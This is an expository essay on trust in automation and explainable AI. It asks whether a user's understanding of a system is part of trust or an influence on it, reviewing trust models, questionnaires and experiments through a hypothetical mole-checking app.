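# Does Understandability Belong in the Evaluation of Trust in Automated Systems?

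## What trust in automation means and where understanding enters

Trust in automation is a field of research on why people use or refuse to use machines that act for them, and whether they do either at the right times. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that researchers still cite for its definitions, defines automation as any technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". This includes autopilots, paper mill controllers and programs that read medical images. In the 1970s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with machines much as it governs how they deal with each other, and laboratory experiments followed.

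Many newer systems come with explanations of how or why they produced an output. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to the methods and interface features that produce these explanations. Researchers disagree about how a user's understanding of a system relates to trust. Some count understanding as part of trust, some treat explanations as a design feature that influences trust, and some hold that trust can rest on a system's performance alone.

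To distinguish the terms, suppose a phone app photographs a mole and labels it harmless or suspicious. On request, it also explains the label by colouring the part of the photograph that influenced it most and adding a phrase such as "uneven border on the left side". The user wants to know whether to see a dermatologist. If the app labels a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) as harmless, the user may start treatment months late. Labelling a harmless mole as suspicious causes worry and an unnecessary appointment that takes an afternoon.

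### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The mole user meets both conditions. If a biopsy had already cleared the mole, the user would not be vulnerable and the question of trust would not arise. Lee and See place attitude in a chain borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore comes after the belief that the app catches most melanomas and before the decision to skip the dermatologist.

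Research on trust between people supplies the other definition in common use. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, which discusses managers, employees and mentors, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another", in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, whether or not the other can be monitored or controlled. This willingness depends partly on perceptions of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the matter at hand, benevolence is goodwill beyond any profit motive, and integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts. Mayer and colleagues treat these perceptions as grounds for trust and state that they are distinct from trust itself. A person's general propensity to trust also contributes, even before there is any evidence about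 the other party. People then act only if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, and the outcome changes how they view the other party the next time.

Ability applies easily to the mole app. Benevolence and integrity fit less well, because Mayer and colleagues meant their definition of trust for a party that seems to act of its own will. They point out that a farmer who plants crops does not trust the weather. An app has no goodwill, so a user who wonders about its benevolence is wondering about the company behind it, and whether that company earns money from needless referrals. Lee and See's equivalents for machines are performance (what a system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers built it).

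Mayer and colleagues' three factors do not include understanding. The closest concept in their account is predictability, which they carefully distinguish from trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, so nobody wants to bring the news. Similarly, if the mole app labelled every mole harmless, any user could understand and predict it within a minute, but it would deserve no trust.

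The two definitions therefore apply the word "trust" to different links in the chain. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) connect them by proposing that a person weighs their attitude towards the system against perceived risk, meaning the gains and losses they would expect without the system, and then forms an intention to use it or not. Someone who faces a year's wait for a dermatologist may rely on an app they think is mediocre, while someone with a dermatologist in the family may ignore an app they think is good. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of recent experiments, still defines trust as the attitude. This definition also has a practical advantage, because researchers can ask about an attitude without measuring every alternative open to the user.

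Trustworthiness is how far the system actually deserves trust for a given task. Mayer and colleagues say that the question "Do you trust them?" must always be qualified with "trust them to do what?" Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of how far the system deserves trust. Wisniewski and colleagues treat this judgement and the attitude of trust as the same thing. The two usually go together, but a user could be convinced by the evidence that the app outperforms most family doctors and still feel uneasy about using it to check their own mole.

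Schlicker and colleagues describe how such judgements form in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) summarises. The system provides cues, such as a stated accuracy, which the user must notice and then use. An accuracy figure doesn't help a user who never opens the page it is on or who can't tell what it means. In this model, even a system's actual trustworthiness depends partly on the user's standards. The same app might deserve the trust of a hiker who wants a prompt to get checked, but not of a dermatologist who wants a diagnosis.

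Reliance means acting on the system's output. Unlike trust, it can be observed. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but Lee and See list other influences, including workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill. Raees and Papangelis add that people may have to rely on a system they trust little. A researcher who counts how often users follow the app's labels has therefore measured reliance, and needs a further argument to draw conclusions about trust.

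### When trust fits the system

More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Lee and See illustrate this by plotting the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical axis. Calibration is how closely the two match, and it is perfect on the diagonal. Trust exceeds what the system can do above the diagonal, which is overtrust, and falls short of it below, which is distrust.

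Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose one version of the mole app catches 95 of 100 melanomas and another catches 60, and users rate their trust in the two at 5.5 and 5.2 out of 7. Resolution is poor because a large difference in capability has produced a tiny difference in trust, even if the ratings would suit a version in between. Specificity is how narrowly trust applies to particular functions or moments. With high functional specificity, a user trusts the app on raised moles and doubts it on marks under a fingernail, if it does well on the first and badly on the second. With high temporal specificity, trust drops for a photograph in bad light and recovers for the next one.

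Lee and See give neither axis of the diagram a unit. That is fine for a sketch, but an experimenter must decide what trust rating an app that catches 80 per cent of melanomas deserves before calling a rating of 5 out of 7 excessive. Changes are easier to interpret. If the app gets much worse and trust stays the same, trust has failed to track the app's performance, whatever the scale.

Trust that does not fit an automated system can lead people to use it badly. The usual terms for this come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), where misuse means over-relying on automation and disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected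 automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

Some researchers do not separate trust as an attitude from reliance as a behaviour. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, use "overtrust" for the act of relying when one should not, which the older vocabulary calls misuse. They also doubt that distrust is simply low trust. They draw on a view from organisational psychology in which low trust means not expecting help, while distrust means expecting harm, so one person can have high trust and high distrust at once. A user who checks moles with the app every month and still books a yearly examination would fit that description. Visser and colleagues concede that there have been few efforts to test this two-dimensional view.

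A user whose trust is perfectly calibrated can still make bad decisions. Suppose an app labels 80 of every 100 photographs correctly, and a user follows it 80% of the time but picks the occasions at random. For every 100 photographs, this user accepts 16 wrong labels and rejects 16 right ones on average. Appropriate reliance, as Raees and Papangelis use the term, requires more than the correct overall level of reliance. The person also has to tell right advice from wrong in each case and act on the difference. Explanations might help with this because, unlike a stated accuracy, they vary from one photograph to the next.

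### Four things that "understandability" can mean

The remark that the mole app is "understandable" could concern the app, its explanations or the person holding the phone.

A system is understandable to the extent that a given user can readily grasp how it works. Most people could understand an app that applied a checklist of three visible features, but almost nobody could understand a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. How understandable an explanation is can be judged separately from the system it describes. The explanation "Uneven border on the left side" is easy to grasp even if the network that produced the label was in fact responding to a shadow.

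Researchers can measure a user's understanding by asking or by testing. Self-rated understanding is how well users say they understand the system, and tested understanding is how well they predict or describe its behaviour, for instance by guessing how the app will label a new photograph.

People's sense that they understand a system can differ from their ability to predict what it will do. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people learn to predict how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes, with a heatmap marking the region that supposedly decided each case. The experimenters knew the true region, so they could make the heatmaps overlap with it by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Participants who saw fully correct heatmaps predicted 69 per cent of the test cases correctly, against 50 per cent by chance, and 59 per cent of them agreed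 that they understood how the AI worked. In the group with the least correct heatmaps, accuracy was only 52.5 per cent, yet 37 per cent still said they understood. Across the experiment, no self-rating correlated with accuracy at more than 0.24.

Tested understanding also takes more than one form. Of the 23 people in the fully correct group who predicted at least 80 per cent of cases, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used. Nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that an abstract shape is hard to put into words, so some of these 11 may have known more than they could say.

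Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, approached the same gap through prediction. When they asked 20 online workers what understanding an AI system meant, most brought up predictability without prompting. In a later experiment with 200 people and a program that classified the sentiment of texts, explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how well people predicted it. Making the program more random worsened people's predictions but did not make it feel less predictable. People who found the program more predictable did predict it better, so their self-ratings had some value. Higher trust, however, was associated with worse prediction, which is a good reason not to substitute one of these measures for another. It is feasible to keep them separate, as *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) does in reporting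 separate scores for perceived trust, perceived understandability and objective understanding.

### Three questions about the mole app

The app's explanation, a coloured patch on the photograph, is a feature that the makers can add or remove. What the user understands from it is in the user's mind. The dispute is over whether that understanding is part of trust or one of the things that influence it.

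Users might sensibly trust the app because a dermatologist recommended it, even if they don't understand its performance. "Ninety per cent accurate" could describe an app that misses one melanoma in ten, or one that catches nearly all of them and raises many false alarms. Few users will ever learn which of their own moles the app got wrong, so experience may not teach them which kind of app they have.

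An explanation that the user understands may make trust higher, better matched to the app's reliability, or both. If the coloured patch sits on a stray hair beside the mole, a user who understands the explanation has reason to trust that label less. Visser and colleagues observe that much XAI research nevertheless assumes that explanations raise trust, and that studies of this link have given mixed results.

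The meaning of a trust score depends on the answers. Wisniewski and colleagues note that many questionnaires mix statements about trust ("The algorithm helps me achieve my goals") with statements about understanding ("I understand what the algorithm should do"). Suppose the makers of the mole app use ten statements with answers from 1 to 5, six on trust in the labels and four on understanding, and every answer averages 3. They add the coloured patches, and the four understanding answers rise to 4 while the six trust answers stay at 3. The total score rises from 3.0 to 3.4, and the makers announce a gain in trust although nobody trusts the labels more than before. If the patches instead expose the app's mistakes and users sensibly lower their trust, the rise in understanding can cancel the fall in trust and leave the score unchanged.

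The scoring of a trust questionnaire can affect what a study appears to show. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) had 213 people adjust a virtual egg cooker using AI recommendations, first for three eggs without explanations and then for three with them. The total score on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2, and the researchers concluded that people trust systems with explanations more. That total combines six subscales, including one on understanding and predictability and another on familiarity. The subscale for trust itself rose from 3.1 to 3.4 out of 5, while the one for understanding did not rise, so the higher total did not come from counting understanding as trust. But the total also included familiarity, which rose by the same 0.3 points, and everyone had had more practice by the second round. Participants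 also cooked more eggs perfectly in that round, 54 per cent against 29, which could raise trust even if understanding stayed the same. Oddly, scores did clearly increase on two separate questions that asked people directly whether they understood the recommendations and the machine.

The mixing continues in newer work. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, gave 20 users of a machine-learning tool a trust questionnaire that covered familiarity, predictability, propensity to trust and confidence, and reported that explanations improved perceived predictability and confidence. All 20 saw explanations, so the study had no comparison group. Mayer and colleagues also treat propensity to trust as a trait that a person has before any dealings with the trusted party, and it is not obvious how an explanation in software could change it.

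## The view that understandability is part of trust

Some researchers included statements about understanding in their trust questionnaires because they saw understanding as part of trust. Their reasons go back to 1980s research on couples, which engineers and psychologists adapted to control rooms. In 2000 Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor turned these ideas into the Human-Computer Trust scale, a questionnaire with "perceived understandability" as one of its five parts. For this part, users rate their own understanding of the system, not of an explanation of it.

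### From couples to control rooms

In 1985 the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna proposed that trust in close relationships develops in three stages. At first it rests on predictability, because each partner has seen enough of the other's behaviour to anticipate more of it. Later it rests on dependability, a judgement about the other's character rather than particular acts. Finally it rests on faith. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for Europe's air traffic agency, describes faith as going beyond the available evidence to future situations. None of these stages requires anyone to know how the other person works; people can predict that a partner will be late, for example, without knowing why.

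Bonnie Muir, whose doctoral research in Toronto began the experimental study of trust in automation, applied this model to machines. In experiments she published with Neville Moray in 1996, operators ran a simulated plant and rated how far they trusted one of its pumps. They also rated the pump's competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility and reliability over time, and their faith in its future ability. According to Kelly and colleagues, competence, meaning whether the machine does its job properly, best captured what operators meant by trust. *Revisiting Trust in Machines* notes that Muir and Moray predicted trust would grow from predictability through dependability to faith, but their results suggested the opposite order. This may be because a new operator has no history with the machine and has to start with faith.

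In the 1980s, Shoshana Zuboff studied how operators adapted to new technology. According to Lee and See's summary of her findings, operators' trust depended first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology operated, and finally on a leap of faith. Understanding takes the place that dependability has in trust between partners. This makes some sense, since a machine has no character to judge, and an operator who wants to look beyond its past behaviour can only consider how it works.

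In 1988, Thomas Sheridan listed understandability as one of seven attributes of trust. The others were reliability, robustness, familiarity, usefulness, dependence and "explication of intention", meaning that the machine shows the user what it will do next. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, restates the list and defines understandability as the automation's transparency in "revealing how and why it is doing what it is doing". Sheridan also considers Muir's predictability akin to understandability, because users who understand a machine can predict its actions. But people can predict a machine's actions without understanding it. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, nearly half of the people who predicted the simulated AI well could not name the pattern it used.

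### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See grouped the grounds for trust given in 14 earlier accounts into three categories, which they call the bases of trust. Each basis is a type of information about the system.

Performance is what the automation does and has done, including its reliability and ability. It depends on the task, so the mole app's record on raised moles is little evidence of how it will perform on marks under a fingernail.

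Process is how the automation operates. Lee and See define it as the degree to which the algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the user's goals. Suppose the app compares a mole's colour with a library of photographs taken in daylight. It could work well at noon but badly under a yellow bathroom lamp, and a user who knew about the library could see why.

Purpose covers why the makers built the automation and whether people are using it as they intended. A user might learn that a hospital designed the app to help adults decide whether to book an examination. That is a reason to trust it for that decision, but not for checking a baby's birthmark.

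Lee and See liken process to Sheridan's understandability. They expect operators to trust automation when they can understand its algorithms and those algorithms seem able to do what the operators want. Understandability satisfies only the first of these conditions. An app that labelled every mole harmless would be easy to understand, but it would not seem able to do what its users want. Understandability therefore gives a user information about process, which can count for or against the system.

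Nine of the 14 accounts include process, but only Zuboff's lists understanding under it. The other entries are qualities of people, such as integrity, openness and consistency. Lee and See group these qualities with understanding because they all shift trust from specific actions to the agent behind them. Someone who knows a colleague's principles can guess what the colleague will do in a new situation, and someone who knows an app's method can form a view about how it will handle a mole it has not yet analyzed. Lee and See add that people can estimate performance from an understanding of process.

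They also expect trust to be more stable when it has several bases than when it has one. Suppose two users of the mole app both rate their trust at 6 out of 7. One knows only that the app was right about three earlier moles. The other also knows that it looks for uneven borders and that a hospital built it. The app then labels a smudge of ink as suspicious. The first user's only basis for trust is the app's record, which is now worse. The second can see that the smudge has an uneven border and may conclude that the app still works on moles.

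Kelly and colleagues describe an example from air traffic control, the Short-term Conflict Alert, which warns controllers that aircraft may be about to come too close. It had known reliability problems, yet controllers came to accept and rely on it. Kelly and colleagues conclude that controllers will trust automation if they understand its limitations and can clearly see its benefits. By contrast, when four controllers were interviewed about possible future tools, a typical comment was that a tool "would never be trustworthy again if it failed". The comparison is only suggestive, because the interviewed controllers were judging proposals, not equipment they knew. Also, understanding a tool's limitations means knowing when it fails, and a controller could learn that from experience without knowing anything about the algorithm.

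Lee and See's evidence that a second basis makes trust more stable comes from research on trust between people. One of their two sources is Rempel and colleagues, who hold that trust based on understanding a partner's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable behaviour alone. A machine's equivalent of motives is its purpose, so their account supports that general claim but does not show that process is the basis to add. A second basis can also weaken trust if it conflicts with the first. Lee and See cite research in which trust suffered particularly when managers' actions contradicted the intentions they had conveyed. A user who learned that the hospital's app was built to detect melanomas, and then that it looked only at a mole's size, might trust it less than someone who knew neither fact.

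### The Human-Computer Trust scale

Madsen and Gregor started from users' ideas about trust, not from Lee and See's three bases, which appeared in this form four years later. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) describe how the scale was built in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*. Madsen and Gregor first asked experienced computer users what they associated with trust in computers, using the nominal group technique, in which people write down ideas alone before the group discusses and ranks them. They then compared the users' ideas with existing theories and checked how far judges agreed about them. Finally, they ran a principal components analysis, a statistical method that can show which statements people tend to answer alike.

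Kelly and colleagues report that Madsen and Gregor began with ten constructs and kept the five with the most predictive validity. Each construct has five statements, and users respond to all 25 on a 12-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".

| Construct | Type of trust | What its five statements cover |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived reliability | Cognitive | The system works properly and responds consistently |
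| Perceived technical competence | Cognitive | Its methods and knowledge are sound, and its advice matches an expert's |
| Perceived understandability | Cognitive | The user can follow the system, anticipate it and get advice from it |
| Faith | Affective | The user believes the advice even when unsure that it is right |
| Personal attachment | Affective | The user likes the system and would miss it |

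The cognitive constructs concern what users conclude by reasoning about the system, and the affective ones concern how they feel about it. One of the five understandability statements is "It is easy to follow what the system does." In another, the user knows what will happen next time "because I understand how it behaves", and in a third, the user understands how the system will help with decisions. The other two concern knowing how to use the system and how to get advice from it.

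In 2017 Eric Chancey and colleagues brought the scale closer to Lee and See's account of trust. They took three of the scale's five constructs and renamed perceived reliability "performance-based trust", faith "purpose-based trust" and perceived understandability "process-based trust". A rating of how well users understand a system thus became a rating of one type of trust in it.

In *Explainable recommendation*, a study of doctors and pharmacists who checked prescriptions with an AI tool, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021) also count perceived understandability among the components of trust. They describe calibrated trust as the successful judgement of both the cognitive and the affective components. They cite earlier research suggesting that the cognitive components matter more for calibration when decisions are critical. This gives designers a practical reason to care about the distinction.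 A pharmacist who has misunderstood how the tool weighs a patient's kidney function can discover and correct the mistake more easily than they could correct a fondness for the tool.

### A basis of trust and a component of trust

Madsen and Gregor's scale treats understandability as part of trust, but Lee and See's theory supports only the weaker conclusion that understandability affects trust. Lee and See define the basis of trust as information about the other party's ability to achieve one's goals. In their chain from beliefs to behaviour, this information shapes beliefs, which come before trust, so the information is not part of trust.

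In ordinary speech, too, understanding is separate from trust. People can naturally say "I trust this app completely, but I have no idea how it works," but it would be very odd to say "I trust this app completely, but I don't expect it to be right." Expecting help seems to be part of what trust means, while understanding does not. This fits Madsen and Gregor's own definition of trust as how far a user is "confident in, and willing to act on the basis of", a computer's advice, since someone can be both without understanding anything about the computer.

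A supporter of this view could reply that understanding can be part of trust without being necessary for it. Researchers often measure socio-economic status, for example, by combining income, education and occupation, and a rich person who left school at 14 can still have a high status. This position is coherent, but if trust were measured this way, a rise in understanding would raise the trust score by arithmetic, as it does in the mole app's ten-statement questionnaire. Researchers could not then use the score to find out whether understanding raises trust.

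Another defence is that there are different kinds of trust, depending on what the trust is based on. The two mole users gave the same rating and then reacted differently to the same mistake, and a researcher who recorded only the rating would have missed why. This is a good reason to record what trust is based on, but the researcher could ask about that separately, without adding the answer to the trust score.

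The older lists of attributes do not settle whether understandability is part of trust, because their compilers mixed parts of trust with causes of trust. In their review, Kelly and colleagues introduce Sheridan's seven items as "attributes or causes" of trust. They then list understandability, reputation and self-confidence among the 12 "dimensions" that they say make up trust. An operator's confidence in their own skill can hardly be part of their trust in a machine. In research by Lee and Moray, which the review cites, it is a separate influence on whether operators rely on automation. Kelly and colleagues later include understanding in a diagram of factors that influence trust. Sheridan is clearer in 2019, classing understandability as a "trustworthiness" property of the automation and keeping only familiarity and dependence as trust attributes of the user.

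### What users say

Madsen and Gregor can answer that computer users came up with the ideas behind the scale and that understandability was among the constructs that survived, so they did not derive it from a theory. If people who say they trust a computer partly mean that they understand it, a definition of trust that leaves out understanding does not match what they mean. This argument is serious because trust is an everyday word and researchers measure it by asking people about it.

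The users named factors that they associated with trust, so understandability may be a cause of trust rather than a part of it. Many people would associate exercise with health, for example, though exercise makes people healthy and is not a part of health. The users were also experienced, and people who know computers well may care more about how a program works than people who have just installed one.

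Other users have given different answers. Jian, Bisantz and Drury collected words related to trust and asked people how closely each was related to it. Kelly and colleagues list the words rated closest to trust in general, trust between people, and trust between people and automated systems. "Trustworthy", "loyalty" and "reliability" appear in all three lists, and no word for understanding appears in any. Muir's operators mostly meant competence by trust. Kelly and colleagues also mention some evidence that air traffic controllers think about whether their systems work, not whether they trust them. Even on Madsen and Gregor's scale, the affective components were stronger indicators of trust than understandability, according to Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the scale.

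### Understanding or ease of use

Even if understanding were part of trust, the scale's five statements might not measure it well. One begins "Although I may not know exactly how the system works" and goes on to say that the user knows how to use it. Someone who has learned to hold the phone steady, take a photograph and read the label could fully agree without any idea how the app judges a mole. They could also agree with another statement, that they know what to do to get advice next time. Both statements seem to measure whether the app is easy to operate. A third statement, that the user understands how the system will help, presupposes that it will help, so a user who understands the app well enough to know that it is useless has no sensible way to answer.

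Sheridan's concept is similarly broad. Sheridan illustrates poor understandability with a buyer who cannot work out how to use a coffee maker from its badly written instructions and returns it in disgust. The buyer has probably not wondered how the machine heats water. Ease of use may well affect whether people keep a product, but they cannot judge from it whether a diagnosis is right.

Madsen and Gregor's scale contains a statement that comes close to Lee and See's definition of process: "The system uses appropriate methods to reach decisions." It belongs to perceived technical competence, not perceived understandability, so when Chancey and colleagues relabelled understandability as process, they chose a construct without the statement that best fits the label. A 2018 questionnaire by Chien and colleagues, reproduced in *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision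 Making?”*, lists almost the same statement about satellite navigation under the heading of process and transparency, next to "GPS is user-friendly."

*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a review of experimental methods, lists vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude as the three elements of trust and warns that some studies may measure something other than trust. A satellite navigation system with large buttons and a clear map could score well on process in Chien and colleagues' questionnaire, even if its users didn't know how it chose a route and had no reason to expect a good one.

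## The view that explanations are a design feature

Some researchers regard an explanation as a design feature, a property of the system that its makers can change. In a satellite navigation system, they would put a line of text such as "avoiding roadworks on the bridge" in the same category as the size of the buttons or the look of the map. They expect the explanation to affect trust only through what the driver perceives. On this view, neither the explanation nor the driver's understanding of it is part of trust, although both can influence it.

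### Hoff and Bashir's three layers

A widely used version of this view is the three-layer model that Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir published in 2015 after reviewing 127 studies of people using automated systems. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Walker, Forster and colleagues name age, gender, culture and personality as influences on it in *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023). Situational trust varies with the circumstances, including the difficulty of the task and the person's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from the person's knowledge or experience of the particular system.

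Hoff and Bashir divide learned trust by when it forms. Initial learned trust exists before a person first uses the system. It draws on experience with similar systems, the brand's reputation and insight into the technology, according to *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies the model to AI tools that reorganise program code. Dynamic learned trust develops during use. A programmer accepts some of the tool's changes, sees how they turn out, and adjusts both their trust in the tool and how much they rely on it next time.

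In Hoff and Bashir's model, system performance and design features both influence dynamic learned trust. System performance includes the automation's reliability, predictability and usefulness, and the type and timing of its errors. Design features include its appearance, ease of use, communication style, transparency and feedback. An explanation is therefore a design feature, like appearance, while predictability, which Madsen and Gregor's scale counts towards understandability, is part of performance.

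McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, explain that design features matter in this model only as far as people think they affect performance. Taken literally, this would exclude the mole app's coloured patch, which appears after the app has chosen a label and cannot make that label more accurate. A more plausible reading is that design features change how well a system seems to perform. Two apps could each miss 10 of 100 melanomas, and users might still think the one with the patch was better.

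Even on this reading, the model is narrower than Lee and See's, in which process and purpose are grounds for trust alongside performance. Suppose the app explains its advice to see a dermatologist by saying "a partner clinic has a free appointment today". Users may well trust the app less, even if its labels seem as accurate as before. Lee and See could attribute the loss of trust to purpose, but it is hard to explain in a model where design features affect trust only through perceived performance. *Designing Trustworthy User Interfaces* (Zieglmeier and Lehene, 2021) avoids this problem by sorting interface features under all three of Lee and See's headings, with transparency under process and reliability under performance.

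If explanations work through perception, designers can raise trust without improving the system. Zieglmeier and Lehene recommend telling users about security measures, for instance that a program is encrypting their data, and acknowledge that the message changes nothing in the code. They also built two versions of a dashboard that showed who had accessed a person's data. The first described its functions in detail and had legible buttons, while the second had no description and its buttons were hard to read. After twelve people tried both, Zieglmeier and Lehene concluded that their design measures can foster trust. But everyone saw the better version first, and the two differed in so many ways that the description may have contributed nothing. The researchers also measured transparency and two other features by the statement "I find the system easy to learn to use", which is about ease of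 use.

The timing of an explanation may also matter. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 drivers read the manual for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, and then drove with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limitations that they never encountered on the road dropped out of their mental picture of the system. An explanation in a manual contributes to initial learned trust but can fade, whereas the mole app can show a new patch with every label.

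Walker and colleagues criticise Hoff and Bashir for not clearly separating situational from learned trust. If a user doubts the mole app in dim light because it once failed in dim light, the doubt could be situational or learned. Walker and colleagues prefer to separate the expectations people bring to a system from the adjustments they make while using it. This distinction also works better for explanations, because a user can learn about both this label and the app in general from a patch on a badly lit photograph.

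Some descriptions of the model also make understanding part of trust again. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes learned trust as "knowledge of a system drawn from past experiences or a current interaction", but knowing that an app misses half of all melanomas would lower trust in it.

### From a cue to a judgement

Hoff and Bashir's model lists the influences on trust, while the Trustworthiness Assessment Model describes how a user uses cues to judge a system. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) bases the latter model on psychological research into how people judge each other's personalities. People can't directly observe that a stranger is extraverted, so they infer it from talkativeness or colourful clothes. For an AI system, the cues can include a company logo, a colleague's opinion or an explanation.

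The same system can deserve more trust from one user than from another, even if their standards are identical. Schlicker and colleagues imagine two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, who both want a system to classify melanomas with 90 per cent accuracy. The system is 95 per cent accurate on light skin and 80 per cent accurate on dark skin, so it meets the standard only for the user with light skin. Four conditions determine whether either user can tell if the system meets their standard.

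A cue must first be relevant, which means it must indicate how trustworthy the system is. Suppose the mole app labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly. The patch falls on the mole, rather than the skin around it, for 76 of the 80 correct labels and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. A user who sees the patch on the mole can then be 81 per cent sure of the label, which is hardly better than the 80 per cent they could assume without a patch. If the patch fell on the mole for only 8 of the 20 wrong labels, the figure would be 90 per cent, and when the patch fell elsewhere, the label would be wrong three times out of four. The position of the patch is a relevant cue only in this second case.

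Relevant cues must also be available. The makers of the mole app provide the patch for every photograph, but a user can't tell from it how accurate the app is on dark skin. The user would need a separate figure for that, which the makers may not have published.

Detecting cues is up to the user. Because the app explains a label only on request, a user in a hurry may read "harmless" and close the app. Others may open the explanation but overlook a pale patch on pale skin. Schlicker and colleagues include time pressure, mood and low screen contrast among the reasons people miss cues.

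Finally, users must interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight, which Schlicker and colleagues call utilization. When the patch lies on a stray hair, one user may realise that the app has mistaken the hair for part of the mole, while another may think the app is good at detecting small details. Schlicker and colleagues also cite research suggesting that lay people give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale tests. A user who has seen three sensible patches may therefore disregard a published error rate from thousands of photographs.

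Schlicker and colleagues represent the resulting judgement, perceived trustworthiness, as a circle divided into the user's impression that the system meets their standards, the impression that it does not, and remaining uncertainty. Trust begins when the favourable area passes a threshold, which is lower for people who trust easily. Suppose the three areas cover 40, 10 and 50 per cent of one user's circle, and the threshold is 55 per cent. After a month of patches on uneven borders, they might cover 60, 15 and 25 per cent, and the user would trust the app. After a month of patches on stray hairs, they might cover 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The explanations would have removed just as much uncertainty, but the user would still not trust the app. Real judgements will rarely change in such a simple way, because Schlicker and colleagues expect that a single cue, or the order in which cues appear,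 can alter them considerably.

A user can also interpret every cue sensibly and still be wrong. Suppose the app states an overall accuracy of 93 per cent, and the user with dark skin sees only sensible patches. This user has good reason to believe the app meets the 90 per cent standard, although it does not for their skin. Schlicker and colleagues would call the judgement justified but inaccurate. Studying the patches more carefully would not help, because they do not contain the necessary information.

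### Output, interpretation and understanding

In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, an explanation is one cue among many. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, looks more closely at how an explanation leads to understanding. It separates three terms that the XAI literature often uses interchangeably. Explainability is the machine's output about its own workings, in words, images or numbers. Interpretability is the user's mental processing of this output, and understanding is the user's resulting mental model of the system.

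The laboratory's researchers illustrate the difference with a photograph that an AI system had classified as a civilian aeroplane. They used LIME, a program that estimates which parts of an image influenced a classification, and displayed its result in four ways. Coloured regions appeared in green alone or in green and red, on either a black background or the original photograph. LIME's calculation was the same each time, but a viewer can more easily see what the regions belong to when the photograph is behind them. The program could also have listed the pixels that influenced the classification. In the researchers' terms, this would make the system explainable but not interpretable, because the list would be too long for anyone to take in.

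In the mole app, the patch and the phrase "uneven border on the left side" are explainability. Interpretability is the user working out that the patch marks the border and that the border influenced the label. Understanding is the more general idea the user forms and applies to the next photograph, perhaps that borders affect the app's labels. This idea may be wrong, so explainability can be high even when the user misunderstands the app.

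It follows that XAI features count as properties of the system's design, but users' understanding of them does not. The makers decide what the explanation program calculates and how the app displays the result, including the colour of the patch. They can influence how a user interprets the patch, but they can't control it. A researcher can therefore treat "patch" and "no patch" as two versions of a design, but has to test users to find out whether they understood the patch.

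The laboratory's researchers then equate understanding with users' perceptions of a system's performance, process and purpose. In their model these perceptions come before trust, so understanding is still separate from trust but no longer from perceived trustworthiness. This seems a mistake, because someone who has compared the app's labels with a dermatologist's findings for years may be a very good judge of its performance and have no idea how it works. On the researchers' definition this person understands the app's performance, but an explanation is supposed to improve understanding of how the app works.

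### Clear to one user, opaque to another

Understandability varies between users of the same design, which is an obvious objection to treating it as a design feature. A dermatologist may see at once why an uneven border matters, while a hiker may not know whether it is good or bad news. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* itself accepts that a system can be transparent to one user and opaque to another. It cites a 2024 study by Ehsan and colleagues in which novices and computer science students interpreted the same explanations differently, and some novices trusted numerical output simply because it was numerical.

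The aeroplane picture shows how easily interpretations can differ. Its caption describes the red regions as negative information, but the text describes them as those least relevant to the classification. A viewer who thinks the red regions counted against "civilian aeroplane" will understand the system differently from one who thinks they hardly mattered.

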